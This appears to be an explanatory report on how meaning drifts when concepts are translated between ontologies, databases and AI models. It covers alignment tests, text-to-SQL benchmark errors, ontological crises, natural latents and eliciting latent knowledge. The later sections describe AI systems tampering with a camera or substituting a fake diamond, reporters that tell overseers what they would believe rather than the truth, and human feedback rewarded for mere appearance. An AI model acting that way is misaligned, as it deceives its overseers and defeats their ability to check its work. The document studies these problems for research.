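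Alignments that pass these tests pair by pair can still conflict when merged. When Rovai merged three approved building alignments, five classes in Brick, a vocabulary for building equipment, could no longer have instances. IES and Brick use "floor" in different senses, but only the disjointness axioms of a third ontology, BOT, exposed the conflict. Once Rovai removed the "floor" correspondence, the merged ontologies passed and implied 290 links between them that nobody had written down. Alignments meant to be used together should therefore also be tested together.

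### Precision and recall over what follows

A logical version of precision and recall counts a correspondence as right if it follows from the reference alignment, even if it isn't listed there. Let $\text{Cn}(X)$ be every correspondence that follows from the two ontologies together with the alignment $X$. For a system's alignment $A$ and a reference alignment $R$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap \text{Cn}(R)|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap \text{Cn}(A)|}{|R|}$$

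Suppose the reference alignment contains only the full formula for accepted papers, which makes AcceptedPaper equivalent to a Paper with an Acceptance. One system proposes that AcceptedPaper is narrower than Paper, and a second proposes that they are equivalent. Ordinary scoring gives both systems zero. The logical version gives the first system a precision of 1, because its correspondence follows from the formula, and a recall of 0, because that correspondence doesn't identify the accepted papers. The second system gets zero for both. The logical version therefore separates a true but incomplete correspondence from a false one, which partial-credit measures such as isAmong can fail to do.

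The measure fails on an inconsistent alignment, which would get perfect recall because everything follows logically from a contradiction. Evaluators therefore have to test consistency first. They also still need a reference alignment, and the ones experts produce contain gaps and disputed correspondences.

### Do the important queries give the same answers?

A more direct test runs the queries that people care about. For each query $q$ on the source data $D_S$, with translation $q'$ on the target data $D_T$, the test requires:

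$$q(D_S) = q'(D_T)$$

The tester chooses the queries, finds records that both databases contain, and compares the results record by record. The conference alignment fails this test for accepted papers, with 50 results against 200, but passes for all submitted papers. If the tester has only an archive of published papers, the query for accepted papers and its translation return the same list, and the test misses the error. The data must therefore include papers for which a right and a wrong translation would return different results. OAEI's conference ontologies could supply some of this data, since one dataset comes filled with instances, in six versions that differ in how much the instances overlap.

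Often the target has no data yet, because the translation is supposed to create it. Database theorists have a concept for this situation, called certain answers. The mapping rules usually leave some facts about the target open, so many target databases are compatible with the same source. An answer is certain if it appears in all of them:

$$\text{certain}(q, I) = \bigcap_{J \in \text{Sol}(I)} q(J)$$

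Here $I$ is the source data and $\text{Sol}(I)$ is the set of target databases that satisfy the mapping rules. Suppose the only rules are that every AcceptedPaper is a Paper and every RejectedPaper is a Paper. For any paper, some database in $\text{Sol}(I)$ does not record it as accepted, so the query for accepted papers has no certain answers, while the query for all papers has 200. If a further rule gives each accepted paper a decision of type Acceptance, the query for accepted papers has 50 certain answers, which is the correct number.

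Under the same theory, a mapping loses information if two different sources have exactly the same compatible targets. Without the rule about decisions, a conference that accepted 50 of its 200 papers and one that rejected them all would have the same compatible targets, and no program could work out which conference the data came from. That loss ruins the query for accepted papers but doesn't affect the query for all papers.

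Certain answers work less well for queries that contain "not". Suppose the rules give each rejected paper a Rejection, and someone asks for the papers without an acceptance. Unless the target allows only one decision per paper, a compatible database could also contain an acceptance for any of them. The query then has no certain answers, even though the conference rejected 150 papers.

A tester without a set of right answers can still check whether the answers relate to one another as they should. For example, the lists of accepted and rejected papers should have no paper in common. If a system translates both AcceptedPaper and RejectedPaper as Paper, both lists contain all 200 papers and the tester can see the fault. The check misses a system that swaps the two classes, because the lists still don't overlap. *LGMT* applies the same idea to reasoning by language models. It rewrites a premise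 using a law of logic, for example "All birds can fly" as "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", and checks whether the model's conclusion stays the same. On six models, this exposed inconsistencies that scoring single answers had missed.

### When the reference answers are wrong

Researchers who translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, usually measure execution accuracy. This is the share of questions for which the system's query returns the same result as a reference query that a person wrote. It rightly accepts a query written differently from the reference, but it depends on the reference queries being correct.

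Many examples in text-to-SQL benchmarks contain annotation errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, January 2026) audited two widely used benchmarks. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model searched for suspicious examples, and SQL experts decided which were wrong. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%).

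Several of these errors are semantic drift introduced by people. Five reference queries about schools in California omit the condition that separates schools from school districts, which is the same mistake as replacing AcceptedPaper with Paper. Another question asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but its reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. In both benchmarks, about 58% of the faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the data or the schema. The problem with some of the others was more an unclear question than a wrong answer. In BIRD, 78 of the 263 faulty examples were ambiguous.

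To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and Zhu took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed it and ran 16 systems on both versions. Scores changed by between −7% and +31% relative to their old values, and systems moved by up to nine places in either direction. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which took it from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

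On 100 questions, a difference of one or two answers can move a system several places, so neither ranking is precise. CHESS's gain of 19 points is much larger than that. For 12 of the questions it gained, Jin and Zhu had changed only the reference query. In 11 of these, CHESS's original query matched the corrected reference, so the benchmark had been marking correct answers as wrong.

Jin and Zhu also found wrong queries that returned right answers. For a question about the slowest driver on the third lap of the French Grand Prix, the reference query sorted lap times as text, which would put a lap of 11 minutes before a lap of 2 minutes. The database contained no lap that long, so the faulty query still gave the right driver. They added an invented lap of just over 11 minutes, which makes the faulty query and a correct one return different drivers, and made similar additions for five other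 questions. These additions hardly affected the ranking, but they take little effort and strengthen the test. A tester could add a rejected paper to the archive of published papers for the same reason.

### Translating back again

A round trip needs no answer key. The tester translates a term into the target, translates the result back and compares it with the original. If $f$ is the translation and $g$ the return journey, the test requires:

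$$g(f(x)) = x$$

The alignment that wrongly treats AcceptedPaper and Paper as equivalent passes the round-trip test. It translates AcceptedPaper to Paper and back to AcceptedPaper, and the result doesn't show that Paper covers four times as many papers. A correct alignment, which records AcceptedPaper as narrower than Paper, fails the test because Paper can't be safely translated back.

A successful round trip shows that $f$ kept the tested terms distinct from one another, but not that any of them kept its meaning. A system that swaps "accepted" and "rejected" in both directions passes every time. So does one that omits the conversion from pounds of force to newtons on the way out and the reverse conversion on the way back.

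A round-trip test can catch more errors if it covers more than one term. If AcceptedPaper and RejectedPaper both become Paper, at least one of them must come back wrong. Testing with a database that already holds other records also helps. If the 50 accepted papers go into an empty database, the same 50 come back, but if the database already holds the 150 rejected papers, 200 come back, all marked as accepted. When a language model does the translating, the model that translates back should not have access to the original, because it may copy the original instead of translating.

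Round-trip tests, which translate data into another schema and back, are good at finding lost detail. For example, translating from openEHR to OMOP turns heart failure class IIIa into class III, and translating back cannot restore the "a". A failed round trip proves less with free text, because "accepted papers" may come back as "successful submissions". The tester then has to decide whether the two phrases mean the same thing, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

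### Asking a model what changed

A language model can make that comparison directly. Ahir used 890 pairs of texts to test several ways of detecting semantic drift in engineering requirements. In 748 pairs, a program had changed something in the second text, such as a number, a unit or an obligation. The other 142 were paraphrases with the same meaning.

Because most pairs contained a change, F1 is misleading here. A detector that raised the alarm for every pair would have an F1 of 0.91. Ahir therefore relies mainly on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which also takes account of correct "no change" answers:

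$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of right and wrong alarms, and $TN$ and $FN$ are the numbers of right and wrong "no change" answers. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

| Method | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that extract and compare numbers, units, obligations and so on | 0.898 | 0.474 |
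| The same comparison, with a model helping to extract the details | 0.918 | 0.501 |
| One model call with six worked examples | 0.983 | 0.888 |
| A model call that also receives the rules' findings | 0.926 | 0.411 |
| Eight agents in sequence, running on fixed rules | 0.898 | 0.474 |

The single call to GPT-4o mini scored far better than every other method. This is weaker evidence against multi-agent systems than it appears, because the eight agents were running on the fixed rules, as they do when a model is unavailable, and so scored exactly the same as those rules. Ahir gives no score on this benchmark for eight agents that use a language model. The method that combined a model with the rules' findings was also at a disadvantage, because it used rules alone for about 200 pairs when the service limited its requests. Ahir also describes a round-trip method but reports no score for it.

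The task also suited the single call, because a program had written the requirements from templates and the six worked examples covered several kinds of change that it planted. On ordinary sentence pairs chosen to share many words, the single call's MCC was 0.45, and adding the rules' findings made almost no difference. The model is old, and a current one might well do better on such sentences.

On a third dataset the MCC was only 0.10, mostly because of how the pairs were labeled. A pair was labeled unchanged if the second sentence follows from the first, as "I own a vehicle" follows from "I own a car". The model flagged nearly all such pairs as changed. Someone who wants to detect broadening would often want them flagged.

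Given "authors of accepted papers" and "authors of papers", a model would very likely detect that "accepted" is missing. The text gives no such clue when the same word has different meanings, as when hospital billing and research use "pneumonia" differently.

### Which test for which use

The right test depends on how people will use the translation. Passing a reasoner's checks matters a great deal for an ontology that software will use to draw conclusions, but very little for a mailing list, which just needs to include the right people. When a translation will serve many queries, a tester can give more weight to the ones people run most often.

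| Use | Main test | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting possible matches | Embedding similarity | Another method for the final choice |
| Merging ontologies for automated reasoning | Coherence and conservativity of everything that will be merged | Human review of terms that share a name |
| Counting records or choosing recipients | The same query on both databases, compared record by record | Records on which likely mistakes would change the answer |
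| Moving data before closing the old system | Round trips with complete records | Certain answers for the queries people will still need |
| Translating questions into SQL | Execution accuracy | An audit of the reference queries |
| Translating instructions or requirements | A model's comparison of the two texts | Fixed rules for numbers, units and obligations |

Time and money rarely rule these tests out. In *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, finding and checking a safe alignment of IES and HQDM took about two minutes on a laptop. Ahir's single-call method processed all 890 pairs in 17 minutes, and the agent that Jin and Zhu used to review BIRD cost $0.44 per question. It is harder to find people who know which queries matter and would recognise a wrong answer.

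## When a goal must be carried into a different model of the world

People who match two schemas can read both, but an AI agent that has learned about the world from data may have no written schema. Its ontology is then the set of concepts in its internal model, which may differ from those of the person who gives it a goal. If a conference organiser wants to invite only people whose papers were accepted, and the agent's model has no concept of acceptance, the goal needs translating before the agent can plan. A mistake in the translation changes what the agent tries to achieve.

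### Same predictions, different concepts

Checking the agent's predictions would not reveal its concepts. Imagine three models that all predict correctly which authors will receive a registration form. One stores a decision for each paper, another stores the reviewers' scores and a pass mark, and a third stores only a list of names. Only the first has a separate concept of acceptance. The philosopher Quine (1975) argued more generally, in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, that two scientific theories can fit every possible observation equally well and still differ.

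Quine held a similar view of language, which philosophers call the indeterminacy of translation. In his best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", and pointing at more rabbits won't settle which, because every rabbit comes with its parts. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) explains that observable behaviour is the only evidence anyone has about meaning, and that even all of it together can't single out one correct translation.

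Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from this problem but point out that concepts converge a great deal in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Researchers have found recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and different networks often develop similar internal representations. This evidence is encouraging, but many of those networks learned from text and images that people made, so they could have picked up human concepts from that data. The evidence also doesn't guarantee that any particular concept will converge.

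### Ontological crises

An agent that replaces its model of the world can lose the concepts that define its goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model and may not appear in it at all.

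A builder could define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which don't depend on its model. De Blanc rejects this because the builder wants certain changes in the world, and a reading is only a proxy for them. An agent whose goal is a high thermometer reading could hold a flame under the thermometer.

He translates the goal instead. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function, which gives every state of the old model a number for how desirable it is. A map $\phi$ takes each state $s$ of the new model to the old states $t$ that it might correspond to, with a probability for each. The new utility function is the composition of the two:

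$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = (U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t)$$

If a new state has a 70% chance of corresponding to an old state worth 10 and a 30% chance of corresponding to one worth 0, its utility is 7. The map runs from the new model to the old because the agent has to evaluate situations as its new model describes them.

The hard part is choosing $\phi$. De Blanc considers models with a finite number of states. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method ignores the names of the states and uses only these tables. It looks for the map that comes closest to pairing the states one to one, together with a return map, $\phi^{-1}$, which may not be an exact inverse.

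A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the starting state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same probabilities as the new model's own table. Corresponding states should also produce the same sensor readings. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the search minimises this total:

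$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

$D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the probabilities in $Q$ approximate those in $P$. It is zero if they are equal and infinite if $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows. (In the formula printed in the paper, the sizes of the tables in the sensor terms don't fit together, so those two terms follow the paper's verbal description instead.)

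### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor that its model divides into four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The search program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several solutions, and the table shows the best of ten runs, with rounded probabilities. The last column adds a different goal for comparison.

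| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 (the right end) | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the goal of standing at the right end, but the other goal becomes ambiguous. In the four-cell corridor, cell 3 was both the third cell from the left and the cell next to the right end. In the five-cell corridor, these are cells 3 and 4 respectively. The translated goal favours cell 4, but a programmer who wanted the third cell from the left would have preferred cell 3. The method can't determine which is right, because neither model's tables record which one the programmer meant.

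De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old cells, where even the two middle ones come back correctly about 85% of the time. But the middle cell of the new corridor comes back correctly only 28% of the time, because the old model has no matching cell.

### Symmetry and missing counterparts

The method can fail when a model is symmetrical. For example, suppose an agent's goal is to be in the east room of two identical-looking rooms, and it can either stay where it is or walk through the door between them. Its new model also has two rooms. Matching east with east gives a total of zero, the best possible score, but so does matching east with west, because the rooms have the same exits and produce the same readings. With the wrong match, the agent goes to the wrong room. Averaging the two maps would give the agent no reason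 to prefer either room. The corridor avoids this problem because its ends look different and its two actions have opposite effects.

An old concept with no counterpart causes a different failure. Suppose the corridor has only two cells, one at each end, and the goal was to stand in a middle cell. The old model includes the reading "neither end", but the new model rules it out everywhere. The term $D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$ is then infinite for every possible map, so the search can't rank them.

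Dropping that term wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because $\phi$ must still match each new cell with old ones. If it matches the two new cells with the two old ends, every position has a utility of zero and the agent has nothing to aim for. If it matches one of them partly with a middle cell, the agent pursues something its programmers never asked for. Unlike a database mapping, a map of this form can't record that a term has no match.

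De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes it will prompt better ones. It applies only to finite models that share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) interprets the paper as saying that small changes in an ontology should leave the utility function nearly the same, and notes that much work remains. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that translating goals is a collection of problems of varying difficulty. One group, which includes the corridor example, concerns granularity. The switch from atoms to quantum physics is a much bigger change.

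### Concepts that are sure to translate

De Blanc's method needs both models. Wentworth and Lorell ask which concepts would translate into a model that nobody has seen yet. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \text{Alice's model}) = P(X_1, X_2 \mid \text{Bob's model})$$

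Alice explains her observations with an unobserved variable in her model, which statisticians call a latent. Bob does the same with a latent of his own, which may be quite different. When can Alice be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers?

The answer depends on two properties. A latent $\Lambda$ is a mediator if it accounts for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. Once someone knows its value, learning $X_1$ gives them no further information about $X_2$:

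$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents are mediators. A variable $\Lambda'$ is redundant if either part of the world is enough to work out its value:

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The colour of a bicycle, for example, is redundant across small patches of a picture of it, because any one patch shows the colour.

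Their first theorem is that a mediator always determines a redundant variable. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Once the mediator's value is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both of these equal $\Lambda'$, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Each value of the mediator therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$.

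Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it is both a mediator and redundant. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. They also prove the converse, that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers is natural. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because once he knows $X_1$, he learns nothing more about $X_2$ by hearing $X_1$ again. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ too, which makes it redundant. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so translation works in both directions.

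Temperature, one of their examples, suggests an answer to the crisis of the agent that switches to quantum physics. Temperature is redundant in a gas at equilibrium, because any sizeable chunk is enough to estimate the temperature of the whole. It is also a mediator, because once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk reveals almost nothing about a chunk some distance away. The agent's new model may have no concept of an atom, but temperature is still a function of its variables if the model makes the same predictions about two chunks of gas as the old one and explains everything the chunks have in common.

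These conditions hold only approximately for a real gas, so the theorems also have approximate versions, which measure the remaining uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In a worked example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times and records the median result, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 tosses.

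The coin's bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, meaning that the batches are independent given the bias. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the two batches are likely to have different medians only if the bias is very close to one half. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The theorem's bound is twice that, so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

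Two coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time will almost always have the same median, so the median does not determine the bias. A goal of "mostly heads" would therefore keep its meaning when translated into a model that tracks the bias, but a goal requiring a 60% bias would lose its meaning in a model that tracks only the median.

### When the guarantee fails

The requirement of identical predictions is hard to meet in an ontological crisis, because an agent often replaces its model when the old one predicts badly. The corridor agent, for example, might switch models after finding that it takes four steps, not three, to get from one end to the other. Its two models predict different readings along the way, so the theorem doesn't apply to those readings. The approximate versions don't help, because they relax the other conditions but still require identical predictions. The agent would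 have to find two other observations for which its models make the same predictions.

When two models disagree, a concept from one may not refer to anything in the other. If Alice expects two thermometers always to match, she can call the value they share "the reading." If Bob expects one of them to be faulty, his model has two readings that can differ, and he can't tell which one Alice means.

For some pairs of observations, no natural latent exists. If Carol tosses her coin only twice, the results are related, since the chance of a second head after a first is two-thirds. But the two results can differ, so no variable with more than one possible value can be worked out from each toss alone. The bias is therefore a mediator but isn't redundant. Bob could use the first toss as his latent, and nobody could calculate the bias from that. Translation would be easy if he happened to use the bias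 too, but Alice has no guarantee that he will.

When the guarantee holds, it is useful for planning, because a planner needs the concept before the observations arrive. To choose between two ways of heating a room, Bob has to evaluate temperatures that nobody has measured yet, and the theorem shows that his model already contains the information. Once the observations arrive, Alice and Bob can both calculate a redundant variable from them, so they hardly need to translate it. The guarantee helps less with concepts that people value but can't reliably observe, because those aren't redundant across anything the agents see.

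Bob's latent also has to be a mediator, meaning that it fully explains why different observations agree. At a conference, the decision email and the printed programme each show whether a paper was accepted, so acceptance is redundant across the two. Any model that fully explains why they agree must therefore contain acceptance in some form. An agent that only sends emails and has no model of the programme has no such agreement to explain, so its model might not contain acceptance.

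### Goals inferred from human ratings

Developers of language models usually infer the goal from people's ratings instead of writing a utility function, and a rating depends on what the person believed had happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people gave positive feedback because they believed the hand had grasped it. A developer who knew what they believed could interpret that feedback as approval of grasping the ball.

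In the theory that Lang and Forré develop, a person judges outcomes by a set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let the vector $\lambda$ give the true strength of each feature in an outcome, $\epsilon$ the strengths that the person believes are present, and $R$ the weight the person gives to each feature. Then:

$$\text{true value} = \lambda \cdot R \qquad \text{rating} = \epsilon \cdot R$$

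Enough varied ratings make it possible to solve for $R$. In one example, a person rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security vulnerability that the person does not notice. These ratings contain no information about the weight on vulnerabilities, so a goal that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as one that penalises them. Adding a fifth piece, in which the person does notice a vulnerability, solves the problem. The person believes this piece is otherwise the same as the one with the hidden vulnerability, so the difference between the two ratings is the weight on vulnerabilities. The person's mistake about the earlier piece does not affect the result, because the calculation uses what the person believed.

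In practice, nobody can list all of a person's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore ask when an AI model's internal features, $\hat\lambda$, could replace them. A sufficient condition is what they call a linear ontology translation, a single matrix $\Psi$ that converts the AI model's features into the person's for every outcome. The same matrix must also convert the beliefs of a simulated evaluator, $\hat\epsilon$, into those of the real one:

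$$\Psi\hat\lambda = \lambda \qquad \Psi\hat\epsilon = \epsilon$$

The true value of an outcome is then $\Psi\hat\lambda \cdot R$, which equals $\hat\lambda \cdot \Psi^{\top}R$, so $\Psi^{\top}R$ gives the goal's weights in the AI model's terms. For example, an AI model might count separately the invitations that go to authors of accepted talks, accepted posters and rejected papers, while the organiser distinguishes only accepted from rejected. If each invitation to an accepted author is worth 1 and each invitation to a rejected author is worth −1:

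$$\Psi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Psi^{\top}R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

As in de Blanc's method, the map runs from the agent's concepts to the person's, and the goal moves in the opposite direction. If $\Psi$ exists and the ratings are varied enough, a developer can fit weights to the simulated evaluator's features without knowing $\Psi$. Weights that reproduce the ratings will then give the right value for every outcome.

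Symmetry can also leave the goal ambiguous. In another example, a person looks from below at a two-by-two grid on which a hand moves and presses a button. Flipping the scene upside down doesn't change what the person sees, so the ratings can't rule out a goal that rewards a press in one position and equally penalises it in the mirror-image position. Lang and Forré remove this ambiguity by assuming that the person doesn't care about the scene's orientation, which has to come from outside the ratings.

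The evidence that such a matrix exists is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, tools for interpreting neural networks, use a linear map to convert a network's internal activity into features people can understand. But the theorem requires an exact translation, and sparse autoencoders can be useful for interpretation without being exact.

A linear map also can't express "and". An item is an accepted paper if it is a paper and has an acceptance, but no weighted sum of those two facts equals 1 when both are true and 0 when only one is. The AI model would need a separate feature for the combination.

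The simulated evaluator is the most speculative part of the proposal. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version that might share a person's blind spots. They acknowledge that a prompt may change a model's answers without changing its internal features. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments on these ideas.

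### Finding the diamond in the agent's model

Even if a correct translation exists, training may produce a different one. Researchers call finding the correct one "ontology identification." Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make diamonds. Its programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since protons consist of quarks and quarks might consist of something else. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is, but not how to find diamonds in the AI's model.

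*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences would produce a good-looking video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere, so the developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

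The report assumes for simplicity that both the person and the predictor use networks of variables linked by probabilities. The person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the point with the diamond and converts it into one of the person's locations. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person who watched the video would believe. Both give the same answers in every case that people can label correctly. They differ when the tampering is too subtle for people to detect, and the training data contains no such cases.

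Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would always produce the direct translator, and for each candidate they try to describe a case where it would fail.

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Prefer the simplest reporter | If the predictor's model is large enough, translating from it is more complex than simulating a person |
| Prefer the reporter that needs the least computation | Translation may involve checking a huge number of variables |
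| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding first | Training may discover things more cheaply than any process that people can follow |
| Have people adopt the model that predicts best | That model may have no variable for a diamond |

The method rejects a proposal as soon as anyone finds one situation in which it would fail, so these failures are possible but not necessarily likely. Christiano and colleagues use this strict standard because they worry that an approach that works on today's systems could stop working on more capable ones with little warning.

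The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later held a contest for new proposals. One idea in its *ELK prize results* uses two situations with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so rewarding reporters whose answers differ would disfavor it. But a reporter could also earn this reward by reacting to an irrelevant difference between the situations.

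*Core assumptions of ELK* objects that the whole approach assumes the predictor has something that corresponds to a diamond, and argues that the problem has no solution if it doesn't. Natural latents partly answer this objection. A diamond's hardness and heat conduction both help to distinguish it from glass, so a model that fully explains why these properties go together would have to contain something like "diamond". But a predictor that learned only from video doesn't have to explain those properties. Successive frames might have only the appearance of a diamond in common, which a good fake would also have.

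Another dispute is over how much a limited set of labels can establish. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the question of where the information would come from if a system correctly extended human concepts to cases nobody had labelled. One reply is that the information comes from assuming the concept has a true boundary and extending the labels cautiously towards it. Quine's problem remains for the unlabelled cases, because several boundaries can fit the same labels. A system could avoid mistakes by refusing to answer whenever those boundaries would classify a case differently, but it might then refuse in exactly the cases where people need help.

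Christiano and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by considering only clear questions about concrete facts. Whether a thief has taken the diamond has a clear answer, even if people would disagree about whether some damaged diamond still counts as a diamond.

### How well this fits databases and language models

A database has no goals and makes no predictions, so these theories apply to it only in part. We can still ask whether one concept is a function of another. Whether a paper was accepted is a function of the second conference database if it records decisions, but not if it records only titles and authors. The guarantee for natural latents doesn't carry over, because a database need not explain everything that two observations have in common. The hospital billing code for pneumonia includes suspected cases and a research term for confirmed pneumonia doesn't, so neither is a function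 of the other.

Language models are a closer fit because they do make predictions. But two models rarely give exactly the same probabilities, and nobody has shown that their internal variables are mediators in the theorem's sense. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers could recognise only some of the structure inside a large language model. They worried most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the model's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and might not look like concepts to a person. They defend their tidy networks of variables as a minimum test. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to be reliable in a real model, though one that succeeds might still fail.

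Agents built from language models can also exchange their internal vectors directly instead of writing messages. *Beyond tokens* (2026) argues that this avoids the loss of meaning that occurs when a sender and a receiver use terms differently, but that people can't read the resulting messages. Exchanging vectors may avoid ambiguous words, but separately trained models can represent the same concept with different vectors, so they would still need a translation between them. An organiser could notice "authors of papers" in a written message that should have specified "authors of accepted papers", but would need special tools to find the same mistake in a vector.

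## How to state a request so that its meaning survives

The conference organiser's request to send out registration forms depended entirely on the label "accepted paper", so when the alignment replaced it with Paper, nothing else in the wording conflicted with the change. A longer version gives the system more to go on:

> Send the registration form to every author of an accepted paper. A paper is accepted if its latest decision is an acceptance. The form reserves a slot to present the paper. Include papers accepted on appeal, but not withdrawn papers. If the database has no term with this meaning and you can't build one from its fields, don't substitute a similar term. Send nothing and ask me.

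This adds a definition, a purpose, two boundary cases and an instruction for when no equivalent exists. Which of them prevents the mistake depends on what the mailing database contains.

| Addition | Database records decisions | Database records only titles and authors |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The system can select the right 50 papers | The system can't apply it |
| Purpose | A reason to doubt a list with rejected papers | The same reason, but no means of correcting the list |
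| Boundary cases | Settle what happens to a few papers | No effect |
| Instruction for a missing equivalent | A safeguard if the definition fails | Stops the mailing |

Given the purpose, a capable model might leave out the rejected authors, but the organiser would be relying on a guess. The definition and the last instruction are more dependable if the system follows them.

### Do models follow definitions?

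Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by attaching definitions to the wrong labels. A model might, for example, receive the definition of a rally under the label "march". It then had to classify news about American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, or sentences from party platforms. Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the definitions it received for 11% of the protest news, 13% of the Pakistan reports and 3% of the platform sentences. It followed the labels' original meanings for 56%, 21% and 30%. Training two small models on human-labelled examples made them follow the original meanings more in all six cases, but reliably made them follow the new definitions more in only one.

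The result suggests caution when a familiar word has an unusual meaning. The test is deliberately perverse, though, and larger models may do better. A person might also suspect a typing error if the definition of a rally appeared under "march". If "accepted" means that the authors have also delivered the final version, a new label such as "cleared for the programme" may be safer. Examples also help. When Mishra and colleagues added labelled examples that matched the new definitions, the models followed those definitions much more often.

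Sometimes the definition is at fault. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses written rules for deciding whether politicians are claiming credit for the results of European summits. Coders who had trained together reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the written rules reached about 0.43, so some of what the first group knew had probably never been written down.

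Tai and Li examine a sample of a model's errors and ask whether the model broke a clear rule, the wording was unclear, the answer key was wrong, or the definition left the answer open. They reword the rules only when the wording was unclear. In both sets of rules they tried, rewording reduced the targeted errors on new documents, although some changes helped one model and not another. The method requires someone to read five to ten documents for each pattern of error, and the smaller of the two studies used nearly 500 documents that people had already labelled.

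### Questions with known answers

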